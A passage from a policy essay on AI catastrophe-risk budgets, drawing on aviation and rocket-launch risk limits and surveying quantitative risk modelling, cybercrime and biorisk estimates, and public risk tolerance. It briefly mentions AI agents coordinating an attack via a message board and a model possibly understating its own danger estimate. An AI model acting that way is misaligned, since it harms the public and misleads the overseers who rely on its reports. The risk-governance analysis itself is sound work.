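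Aviation's limit applies to each flight hour, but British regulators derived it by dividing a larger figure. The FAA gives the history in an appendix to its guidance.

1. In the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, Britain's civil aviation regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. It roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. All such faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
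3. Analysing every hazard to show that the sum stayed below 10⁻⁷ turned out to be somewhat impractical. The regulator instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share. 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, starts from the same 10% and the same accident rate, which it attributes to historical evidence. The figure of 100 conditions was only an assumption, so an aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk.

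Aviation can tolerate this looseness because it has never relied on the number alone. Its rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate targets, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. An AI regulator that copied the number without the single-failure rule would leave out much of what keeps aircraft safe.

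Aviation also divides a rate rather than a yearly total. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows five severe accidents a year from system faults. If they fly 100 million hours, it allows ten.

### One limit for three rocket hazards

Giving each hazard its own share of the budget can cause problems, as it did in the regulation of American rocket launches. Regulators limit expected casualties, the average number of people outside the launch crew whom one launch would injure or kill. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined.

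The total limit hardly changed, from 90 in a million to 100 in a million, but operators could now use the whole allowance on any one hazard. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* gives an example of a flight restricted by the old separate limits. For one Falcon 9 flight, analysts estimated a risk of 76 in a million for the ascent and the return of the first stage, 7 for flying over Europe and less than 3 for disposing of the upper stage. Almost all of this risk came from debris, so the flight was far over the debris limit and needed a waiver, even though its total was below 90.

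The new limit has only one significant figure, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 100 in a million and passes. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this effectively raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that the estimates are too uncertain for a second digit to be meaningful. The Delta II rocket had flown 227 times, yet valid methods gave estimates of its chance of failure from under 2% to over 4%.

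The agency took its new figure from the US Air Force and NASA. The Air Force had conducted over 5,000 launches under the old limit before it relaxed its own rule. No AI regulator would have a record like that. Like the old limit, the new one applies to each launch, so the yearly risk still grows with the number of launches.

### An AI budget in forty shares

A yearly budget would also fix the total. For example, a regulator could apply the British anchor of 1 in 5,000 a year for an event that kills 50 or more people to the whole AI industry. In the table, the regulator reserves half of this budget for hazards that nobody has modelled and divides the rest equally.

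| Step | Amount, per million per year |
|---|---|
| Ceiling for the industry | 200 |
| Left after holding back half | 100 |
| Each of five developers | 20 |
| Each of a developer's two models | 10 |
| Each of four hazard classes | 2.5 |

The four classes might be biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. There are 40 shares, and each allows one catastrophe in 400,000 years.

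Adding the shares is safer than multiplying the failure rates of safeguards, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures tend to happen together. But 2.5 in a million looks far more precise than any estimate of AI risk. If the regulator rounded as generously as the FAA does, every share could be exceeded by 50%. The total for modelled hazards could then reach 150 in a million, which would use up half of the reserve.

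Equal shares for each hazard would also repeat the Falcon 9 problem. A coding model with a cyberattack risk of 6 in a million and almost no other risk would fail, although its total risk is well below 10 in a million. The regulator could pool the four classes if developers measure all of them in the same unit. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also makes it easier to spend safety money consistently, though Koessler and colleagues point out that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates without any limit.

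Pooling has a drawback when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A developer with good data on cyberattacks but hardly any on biological weapons could make room in its budget by giving a low estimate for biological weapons. A cap of perhaps 5 in a million on each class would make this harder while leaving some flexibility.

### The half held back

Half is an arbitrary amount to hold back, and the older industries don't offer a better one. Aviation has a reserve by accident, because an aircraft with 60 catastrophic failure conditions leaves 40 of the 100 shares unused. The current US launch rule (*Safety criteria*, eCFR) names the same three hazards and leaves the head of the FAA to determine the risk from any other.

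Holding back half of the budget as a reserve leaves room for hazards discovered later. Before July 2026, for example, a list of hazards might easily have omitted hundreds of AI agents organising an attack through a message board. With a reserve, the regulator could allot 10 in a million to that hazard without reducing the shares it had already assigned. But the reserve makes the limits on known hazards twice as strict without making unknown hazards less likely, and the risk from those hazards could still exceed the entire ceiling.

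The regulator might also want to release part of the reserve as evidence accumulates. The FAA allows something similar for novel aircraft systems, where engineers who lack data build in extra caution and can relax it once the system has been in service, for example by checking it less often. This could work only for AI failures that happen often enough to be counted. Even if the true risk of a catastrophe were 1 in 100 a year, 50 times the ceiling, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without one.

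### Equal shares, trading and new developers

Dividing the budget equally among developers is simple, but it gives a company with a billion users the same allowance as one with a million. Dividing it in proportion to each company's current risk would reward the most dangerous companies with the largest shares. Dividing it by number of users seems fairer, though it would favour companies that are already large.

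*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes scoring each model by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach, much as bank regulators weight a bank's assets by their riskiness. A sector-wide coordinator would update the score whenever a model's reach changed. A powerful model would never get a reach of zero, even in a sealed test environment. The score might show roughly how much of the budget each model uses. But both factors are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models of the day. If every model became twice as autonomous, the autonomy factors would stay the same, so the scores can't show whether total use of the budget has grown.

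Developers could also trade their shares. Suppose two developers each hold a share of 20 in a million. The first is at its limit and could reduce its risk to 15 in a million for £10 million. The second is at 25 in a million and would have to spend £100 million to reach 20. If the second pays the first £50 million for 5 in a million of its share, the first reduces its risk to 15 and their combined risk falls from 45 to 40 in a million. The safeguards cost £10 million instead of £100 million.

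With carbon permits, inspectors can check emissions against the fuel a power station burns. The first developer's reduction in risk can only be estimated, and both parties gain if the estimate is too optimistic, so an outside assessor would have to approve every trade. A rich company might also buy up shares of the budget to keep its rivals' models off the market.

Existing proposals avoid the measurement problem by trading computing power instead of risk. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses Plan A, a scenario in which countries cap their total production of computing power and robots. Governments auction permits, which companies may then trade. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap the computing power that companies use each year to run models for consumers, though it aims to improve efficiency rather than prevent catastrophes. It contrasts this cap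 with emissions credit schemes, which set a baseline for each company but no overall cap, so total emissions can still rise as the economy grows. A per-use limit has the same weakness, because total risk can still rise as the number of uses grows. But compute permits don't track risk either, since the same amount of computing power can produce birthday poems or help with a pathogen.

A fixed total is hard to share when new developers can enter. If a sixth company enters and the regulator divides the 100 in a million again, each of the first five loses a sixth of its share and may have to add safeguards because of a competitor's decision. If the regulator instead gives each newcomer another 20 in a million, the tenth developer brings the total to 200 and uses up the reserve. The regulator could set aside 20 in a million for newcomers at the start, which would leave 16 for each of the original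 five, or make newcomers buy shares from established companies. Setting some aside seems better, because established companies may not sell many shares to future rivals.

### Models that overlap or work together

The example gives each developer two models, but a company that releases one every four months and keeps each in service for a year has three running at once. If each model had its own share, that company would get 30 in a million instead of 20. It therefore makes more sense to give the share to the developer and let it decide how many models to run. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template bill for American states, similarly adds up the harm from all of a developer's models. It would make developers liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 or more deaths from those models combined over any twelve months.

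A developer could also count each model against the budget in proportion to its time in service, so that three months would use a quarter of the yearly figure. This method suits only part of the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of having a model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the risk of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on how much its abilities grow. Over a year, a company that replaced its model every three months would incur the same monthly risk as if it had kept one model, but it would incur the risk of four advances. The budget would need to count each advance as well as each month.

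Several models can also cause harm together. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in a million if attackers can use only one of two models, and 10 in a million if they can use both. If each developer tests only its own model, their estimates add up to 2 in a million and omit the other 8. The regulator can correct this only after someone discovers the combined risk. It could then count the full 10 against each developer's budget, which is cautious but counts the same attack twice, or count 5 against each.

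Aircraft makers have to look for such interactions. Under the FAA's guidance, they examine equipment installed close together, outside events such as a bird strike that could damage several systems at once, and errors in design or maintenance that could affect them all. They can do this because they have access to the whole aircraft. For AI, a regulator or an outside evaluator with access to several companies' models would have to do this work.

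The Future of Life Institute's bill would leave the division to the courts. Every developer in the chain that led to a model would be liable for the whole harm, and a developer that paid could recover money from the others according to how much each had contributed. This works when one company built its model on another's, but less well when an attacker combines two unrelated models. A budget also has to divide the risk before any harm occurs, when there is much less evidence about who contributed what.

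### Weights that anyone can download

A hosted model stops counting against the yearly budget when its developer withdraws it, but a model with published weights keeps counting every year. If a developer publishes one such model a year and each adds 3 in a million to the yearly risk, the seventh brings the developer's total to 21 in a million. That exceeds its share of 20 in a million, even if it runs no models itself, and it has no way to bring the total back down.

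No one can count how often a model with published weights is used. A single download may go unused or serve a million customers, and people can make further copies. A survey of commercial hosting services would mostly find honest users. The amount deducted from the yearly risk budget for published weights would therefore have to come from an estimate of how many people might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

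The regulator could count several years of a model's risk against the budget at release, while the developer can still change its mind. The Future of Life Institute's bill similarly makes the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years. If the regulator counted five years of risk, a model that adds 3 in a million a year would use 15 of the developer's 20 in a million in its first year. But the copies don't disappear after five years. An old model may become less dangerous as attackers move to stronger ones and defences improve, or more dangerous as people find better ways to retrain it.

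A retrained model must also count against someone's share. If everyone who modified a model received a share, the budget would soon run out. The bill makes the original developer liable for models derived from its weights. The same rule seems right for a budget that covers only catastrophes, because only the original developer could have prevented all the later versions.

A budget that covered only the models companies still run would leave out published weights, which could account for much of the total risk from AI. The rules for rocket launches have a similar gap. ACTA pointed out that a spacecraft that fails in orbit and later falls out of control counts towards neither the launch limit nor the re-entry limit. The FAA agreed, and explained that the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries. That gap is small because few spacecraft fall this way.

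### Who could hold the budget

The main advantage of a yearly budget over a per-use limit is that the risk allowed per use falls automatically as use grows. This can also put a careful developer at a disadvantage when it wins users from a careless rival.

The main disadvantage is that no developer controls the total risk. A company can stay within its share while others exceed theirs, or while a foreign company with no share adds to the risk. Ziosi and colleagues list the accumulation of risk across the industry as an open problem, partly because companies measure risk differently. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make each company pay part of the cost of its competitors' catastrophes. Companies would then have a reason to share safety tools, but they still couldn't stop a reckless competitor.

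Whoever holds the budget must therefore see every developer's estimates and be able to order any developer to stop. A government agency is the obvious candidate. The European think tank CFG finds that agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes that the government set binding standards for AI developers, receive their confidential filings and publish an annual report on the filings in aggregate. ARI would also assign one verifier to each area of risk, which could make companies' estimates easier to add up. An agency with these powers would have much of what it needed to run a budget, at least for companies within its jurisdiction.

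It would need an international partner for the rest. *Taking control* (2023) describes national and international regulators that would monitor AI development together, raise an alarm when risk passed an acceptable threshold, and halt development or withdraw a model.

Some researchers have proposed parts of a budget for AI. *CENTRY* (2026) divides an organisation's maximum risk among its datasets, hardware and models, and continually re-estimates how much of the budget each has used. This could help a company locate a problem, but it doesn't divide risk between companies.

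The closest proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote Plan A. It covers only the risk that AI permanently takes control from humanity. As an example, the group supposes that regulation could reduce this risk from 75% to around 40% over the period in which AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The group says this comes to roughly 1% per company per month with three leading companies. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The group admits that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

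The division also depends on how long the period lasts. The group expects it to last 18 months at full speed, in which case three companies at just under 1% a month each would reach a total of 40%. But the regulation is meant to slow development. If the period stretched to 30 months, 1% a month each would add up to about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit below 0.6%.

Gan finds that a monthly ceiling can even increase the total risk. In his model, a ceiling reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 64.5% if safety research is as productive as he assumes. If the research is only a quarter as productive, the ceiling delays development by more than six years, and the chance of catastrophe rises slightly, from 97.9% to 98.6%, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. A yearly budget also renews, so the risk accumulates. At 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance of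 at least one catastrophe over 50 years is about 1%. A regulator that cares about the total risk over a lifetime must therefore also decide how many years the budget should cover.

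## Whether the risk can be estimated before the uses are known

Dividing a yearly risk budget among models requires an estimate of how much risk each model would add. Developers can't list everything people will ask a model to do, but for some harms they may not need to. Risk modellers start with a harm, such as a ransomware attack on a small business, and estimate who might cause it, how often they would try and how much an AI model would help them.

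Risk has to be estimated for a fairly specific harm. "Cybercrime" covers both teenagers who steal passwords and governments that sabotage power grids, and an AI model may help the teenagers far more than the governments. Risk modellers therefore choose a limited set of scenarios and hope that these represent the rest.

### Six steps from a scenario to a number

SaferAI has published a detailed procedure for this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define the risk in each scenario as a product of three factors:

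risk per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They estimate it in six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method, for example a criminal gang that attacks small businesses with ransomware.
2. Build a risk model of each scenario. For a cyberattack, this needs the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
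3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence that could show how much AI helps, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible yearly damage.

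In an invented example, 200 gangs each attack 50 businesses a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The damage is $200 million a year. If AI brings in 10% more gangs, lets each make 20% more attacks and raises the success rate to 2.5%, the damage rises by 65% to $330 million, even though no single factor rises by more than 25%.

The result can be a likelihood and a severity, such as a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in yearly damage, which a regulator can compare directly with a risk tolerance. Murray and colleagues see another advantage in numeric predictions, which are much easier to refute than a prediction of "significant" damage. If they predict a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't change, they know to look for a mistake.

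The weakest step in the estimate is inferring a change in crime from a test score. In a companion study of cyberattacks, the SaferAI team relied partly on Cybench, but Anterola and colleagues report that leading models now solve about 93% of its tasks. Cybench can therefore hardly distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. The team also experimented with using language models in place of experts, and a panel of human experts assessed only one of the study's nine scenarios.

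### $68 billion of added cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues use the same approach to estimate how much harm one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could add. Their baseline for cybercrime without AI is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from other researchers, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for security spending. The total includes that spending but not stolen intellectual property. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

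They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate what the model would add to each if anyone could use it through a programming interface. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each. They assume that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of the extra attempts succeed:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

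The table groups their results by the skill of the attacker, from lowest to highest.

| Kind of attack | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
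| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Only the baseline total has an outside source. The split between kinds of attack, the number of extra attempts and nearly all the success rates are the researchers' own assumptions. They chose the values for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion.

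The 60% success rate does come from a test. AISI had Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it completed in six of ten runs. But the researchers also estimated the same probability by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%. They report this sevenfold difference as an open question and use the 60%. Using 8.4% instead would reduce the added harm at large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. It would also put the success rate for attackers with AI help far below the 50% assumed for those without it, so at least one of the inputs is probably wrong.

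The test has little effect on the total. The researchers calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion, because most of the total comes from an assumed 10% to 20% increase in ordinary fraud and malware. But their estimate includes only extra attempts and assumes the model does not help existing attackers. If AI also raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

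Another large omission is defence, since the same model can also help companies find weaknesses and filter fraudulent emails. Anterola and colleagues check how much this could matter by reducing the added harm in the first two rows, where they think AI defences are most mature. The total falls to $55.5 billion with a 25% reduction, $43.1 billion with 50%, and $30.7 billion with 75%. Even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm in those rows, about $18 billion would remain.

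### The 1.5% target

To work out how much access to allow, Anterola and colleagues compare the $67.9 billion total with a limit of $1 billion. The limit is about 1.5% of the total, so safeguards would have to reduce the model's exposure to criminals to 1.5% of what it is under public access. For a limit of $500 million, exposure would have to fall to 0.74%.

Their estimates for other release conditions range from $136 billion for published weights to less than $10 million for internal use. Public access with safety filters comes to $39 billion, and access for vetted customers to $0.32 billion. The figure for vetted customers is well under the limit, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that vetting reduces exposure to 0.1% for the least skilled attackers and 9% for the most skilled, or about 0.5% on average. If exposure were four times as high, vetted access would exceed the limit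 too. They therefore treat 1.5% exposure as a target for auditors, who would need to measure things like how often a false identity passes the checks and how often users get around the safeguards.

The result for public access is much more robust to the choice of baseline. The added harm would still be $13.6 billion if the baseline were only $100 billion, and over $2 billion if the baseline were just the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI.

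The $1 billion figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. Anterola and colleagues say they use the legal figure only as a rough reference. Most of their total comes from small crimes, none of which would come near $1 billion in damage. The largest item, phishing, consists of 1.92 million successful thefts of $10,000 each.

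Their inputs also allow a rough estimate of how often the incidents the law covers would occur. In the bottom row of attacks, the average loss is $3 billion or $10 billion, and multiplying the extra attempts by their chance of success gives about one extra incident in 380 years. But attacks on software suppliers, with an average loss of $500 million, would happen about once every three years. If one in ten of these cost over $1 billion, incidents of that size would occur about once every 26 years. The estimate depends mainly on how widely losses vary around the average, and the researchers give only averages. The simulation that Murray and colleagues recommend could include this variation, but Anterola and colleagues leave that step for later.

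The money figures don't determine their proposed threshold either. They would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, and they say this rule would stand even if the estimate of harm changed. That seems wise, given how little the test affects the estimate. But it means that even their most developed case ends with a capability threshold, and they use the estimate to explain why the capability matters.

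### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the average chances of success at each stage can give too low an estimate if the same people tend to succeed at every stage. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who pass each of two stages 90% of the time, and half are novices who pass each 10% of the time. The average chance of passing each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But 81% of the experts and 1% of the novices pass both stages, so the true figure is 41%.

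AI abilities are also likely to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware will probably be good at hiding it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models still treat their factors as independent. Estimating every connection soon becomes impractical as factors are added, since five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45.

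A Bayesian network is one way to include the connections that matter most. It is a diagram of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables leading to it. When somebody enters new evidence, such as a better test score, a program updates the probabilities throughout the network. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes this method and sketches a network for phishing. Its final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email, which depends on how well AI writes the email and how well the company filters its mail.

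They do not calculate a risk figure, but they collect evidence that could go into one. In one experiment, fully automated phishing persuaded 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. In the same study, a language model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If the two rates were independent, 2.75% of the automated messages would get past the filter and 54% of those would succeed, or about 1.5% overall. But the messages that get past the filter may also be the most persuasive, in which case the figure could be as high as 2.75%. A network can include that dependence if somebody can estimate it.

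The tables grow quickly as variables are added. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. An ordinary network also can't include feedback, such as attackers changing their methods after companies improve their filters. Some of the data may be biased, since security firms have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats. A network could give the probability that a risk is "intolerable", but the researchers accept that society has to decide where that level begins.

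*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) takes a different approach. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers applied to nuclear reactors in the 1970s, breaks an accident down into smaller failures and estimates the chance of each. It works best when people can list the ways a system might fail. For AI, the paper replaces that list with a systematic search through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forward from a capability to a harm and backward from a harm to the capabilities it would require.

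Murray and colleagues describe the likelihood of each harmful scenario as the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Assessors put likelihoods into broad bands instead of giving exact values, and they record their assumptions. This avoids false precision, but the uncertainty in the three probabilities still compounds.

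The broad search is more likely than a hand-picked set of scenarios to reveal a danger that nobody has discussed. Murray and colleagues object that it may produce more scenarios than anyone can assess. A developer could reasonably use the search to find dangers and reserve detailed calculations for the few that could use up most of its risk budget.

### Forecasting epidemics without a record of attacks

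Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biological weapons. For cybercrime, they can compare each factor with some record, such as reports of break-ins or runs on a simulated network. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is hardly any record of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people would die. Experts could estimate every value, but nobody could check the result against events. There is also no widely validated test of whether AI helps with the whole process. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, and a large gain in knowledge may change the final probability very little if practical obstacles remain. Those obstacles may also be weakening, so an estimate can't be relied on for long.

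Other researchers have estimated the risk numerically. Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers what would happen if AI gave another 10% of science graduates certain dangerous laboratory skills and helped them plan attacks. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, though all their forecasts were highly uncertain.

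These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. On the British F-N line with a slope of 1, the limit for an event of that size is once in about 140 million years. The added risk Righetti estimates is over a million times that limit, so even an estimate this rough could show that a model with those effects exceeds the limit.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain abilities or developers introduced safeguards. One of the abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% without the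 added abilities and 1.5% with them.

The result is similar to Righetti's, although the institute included attacks by groups and set a lower minimum death toll. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rest on judgements about attacks that have not happened rather than on measurements. A median also hides disagreement. If half the experts had said 0.03% and half 3%, a regulator would need to know about that split more than the median.

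Experiments can bring opinions closer together. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, and the institute asked experts and forecasters to predict the outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. The new evidence may have persuaded them, but some may have just moved towards the group. Separating the two effects would require showing some people the results without the other forecasts.

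A broader survey produced much higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts for three rounds of questions about 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity it might reach over the next five years. They could revise their answers after reading other people's reasons. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

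For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts gave an average 21% chance of catastrophe if current practices continued, and 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. The 95% interval around the 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, but it reflects only uncertainty about the group's average. Individual experts' estimates differed sharply.

Much of the difference from the epidemic forecasts may come from what the experts were picturing. An expert who accepted Anterola and colleagues' figure of $68 billion a year would reach $340 billion over five years, well past the financial threshold, without any single disaster. An expert thinking of a single attack would give a far lower probability. The survey also accepted volunteers, which may have attracted experts who were already worried. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.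 The percentages are more useful for deciding which risks to study first than for checking whether a model is within a limit.

### What the workshop left unresolved

The 22 experts at the workshop on risk modelling did not agree on a standard method. They couldn't say which structure suits which risk, or how to compare results when two teams model the same scenario differently. Using several risk models at once, as climate scientists do, had more support. Two teams' estimates of yearly damage may differ by a factor of ten, but the teams may still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, and that may be all a developer needs to choose one.

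The size of the number matters for a risk tolerance, but participants pointed out that many current estimates may be lower bounds because they include only some of the scenarios. Suppose the limit is 10 in a million a year. If the modelled scenarios add up to 12 in a million, the AI model exceeds the limit regardless of which scenarios were left out. If they add up to 6, it may still exceed the limit, because the missing scenarios could add another 1 or another 100. A partial risk model is therefore more useful for rejecting an AI model than for approving one, even when all its figures are correct.

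Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve its estimates. Many workshop participants doubted that the data justified complicated risk models, which can look precise while depending on guesses. The workshop paper suggests varying each input to see which ones change the result, and checking individual parts against experiments, such as trials of how much an AI model helps novice hackers. These checks can reveal flaws in a risk model but can't confirm that its estimates are right, because the catastrophes it is meant to predict have not occurred and the estimates are meant to help prevent them.

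It is also unclear who should estimate the risk. Few people understand both AI and the relevant weapons or crimes, and good general forecasters may not know enough about the technical details. Language models are cheap and always available, and some studies have found that their estimates correlate well with those of human experts. But if a developer used its own model to estimate that model's danger, the model might one day have an incentive to give a low estimate. Policymakers may also trust a machine's estimate less, even when it is accurate.

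Some participants wanted developers to produce the first risk model and outsiders to test it. The paper warns against letting one organisation both advise a developer and audit it. The outsiders would need details that could help an attacker, so participants favoured giving trusted technical bodies more information than the public would get. They also considered creating a body like the UN's climate panel to combine estimates from independent teams, but worried that governments and companies would press it to play down the risk.

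They disagreed about how often to update an estimate, though most thought new evidence, not just the calendar, should trigger a revision. For AI, this could mean revising the estimate with every major release. A group that takes six months to question its experts might finish after the model it studied has been replaced.

### Which hazards can carry a number now

The best candidates for a numeric estimate are harms that happen often and leave records, such as phishing, payment fraud or wrong drug doses from a hosted chatbot. A developer could reasonably state a number and a range for these harms before release, and outsiders could soon check both against the records.

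An estimate of the harm from cybercrime as a whole is accurate to within about a factor of ten. That is precise enough to conclude that public access to a strong hacking model could add billions of dollars of harm a year if defences did not improve as well, but not to decide whether a particular vetting scheme keeps the harm under $1 billion.

Experts can estimate the risk of an engineered epidemic only as a conditional forecast. They think the yearly risk rises from about 0.3% to 1.5% if a model has certain abilities. A regulator could use this forecast to decide that such a model needs strong safeguards, but not to certify that the safeguards had brought the risk below one in a million.

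The chance of losing control of an AI system is even harder to estimate, since there are no past cases to learn from. Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress instead of estimating the harm from AI that automates its own research. Their proposed threshold is progress at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. By their calculation, Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the earlier rate in the months before Mythos Preview, which is below the threshold. The threshold is clear and can be checked, but it doesn't measure how likely the models are to cause harm.

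Murray and colleagues don't claim that their scenario models work for diffuse harms that build up through many small effects, such as disruption of the job market. Adding up separate scenarios also misses the links between them. For instance, stolen passwords are often the first step in a ransomware attack, so an AI model that makes passwords easier to steal also makes ransomware more common. If one person can run thousands of AI attackers at once, the number of attempted attacks may no longer depend on the number of criminals.

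A use that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the estimated total, however long the simulation runs. The 90% interval around that total covers only uncertainty about the listed scenarios, so a regulator would still need a margin for unlisted ones, similar to the reserve in a yearly budget.

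## How high the limit should be and who should set it

A regulator that has estimated a model's risk still needs a limit to compare the estimate with. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate ways of justifying such a limit, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Relying on expert opinion scored 0.63, copying other industries 0.61, weighing costs against benefits 0.59, and inferring the limit from risks people already take −0.02. Even the highest score shows only mild agreement, and the methods give limits that differ by many powers of ten.

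### Risks that people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr proposed using accident records to find acceptable levels of risk. He reasoned that, through trial, error and correction, society had reached an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*, he compared deaths per person per hour of exposure with the average yearly benefit to each person involved. He found that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones.

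The risks of an AI model can be voluntary for its users and involuntary for everybody else. If users accept a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death, Starr's ratio of 1,000 to one would limit the yearly risk to bystanders to one in 10 million.

Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Starr recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of one death per 10,000 people a year, about the risk of routine living, and a design target of one per 100 million. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that the event happens. Starr's figures would therefore put the limit on extinction risk between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million a year.

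Accident records show which risks people have put up with, which may not be the ones they would choose if they knew the risks and had alternatives. Starr acknowledged that authorities and dogma can influence which involuntary risks the public accepts. A more serious problem for AI is that trial and error works only if society survives its errors. Car crashes can lead to seat belts and speed limits, but nobody would be left to correct a limit on extinction risk that proved too lenient.

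### Asking people

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants generally thought current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. They would accept more risk from an activity with larger benefits, but also cared how dreadful and unfamiliar the danger was. When other researchers repeated the study almost 40 years later, people ranked the risks in nearly the same order, and dread mattered even more. Since an AI catastrophe would be dreadful and unfamiliar, people may want a stricter limit on it than on car crashes that kill as many people.

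*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

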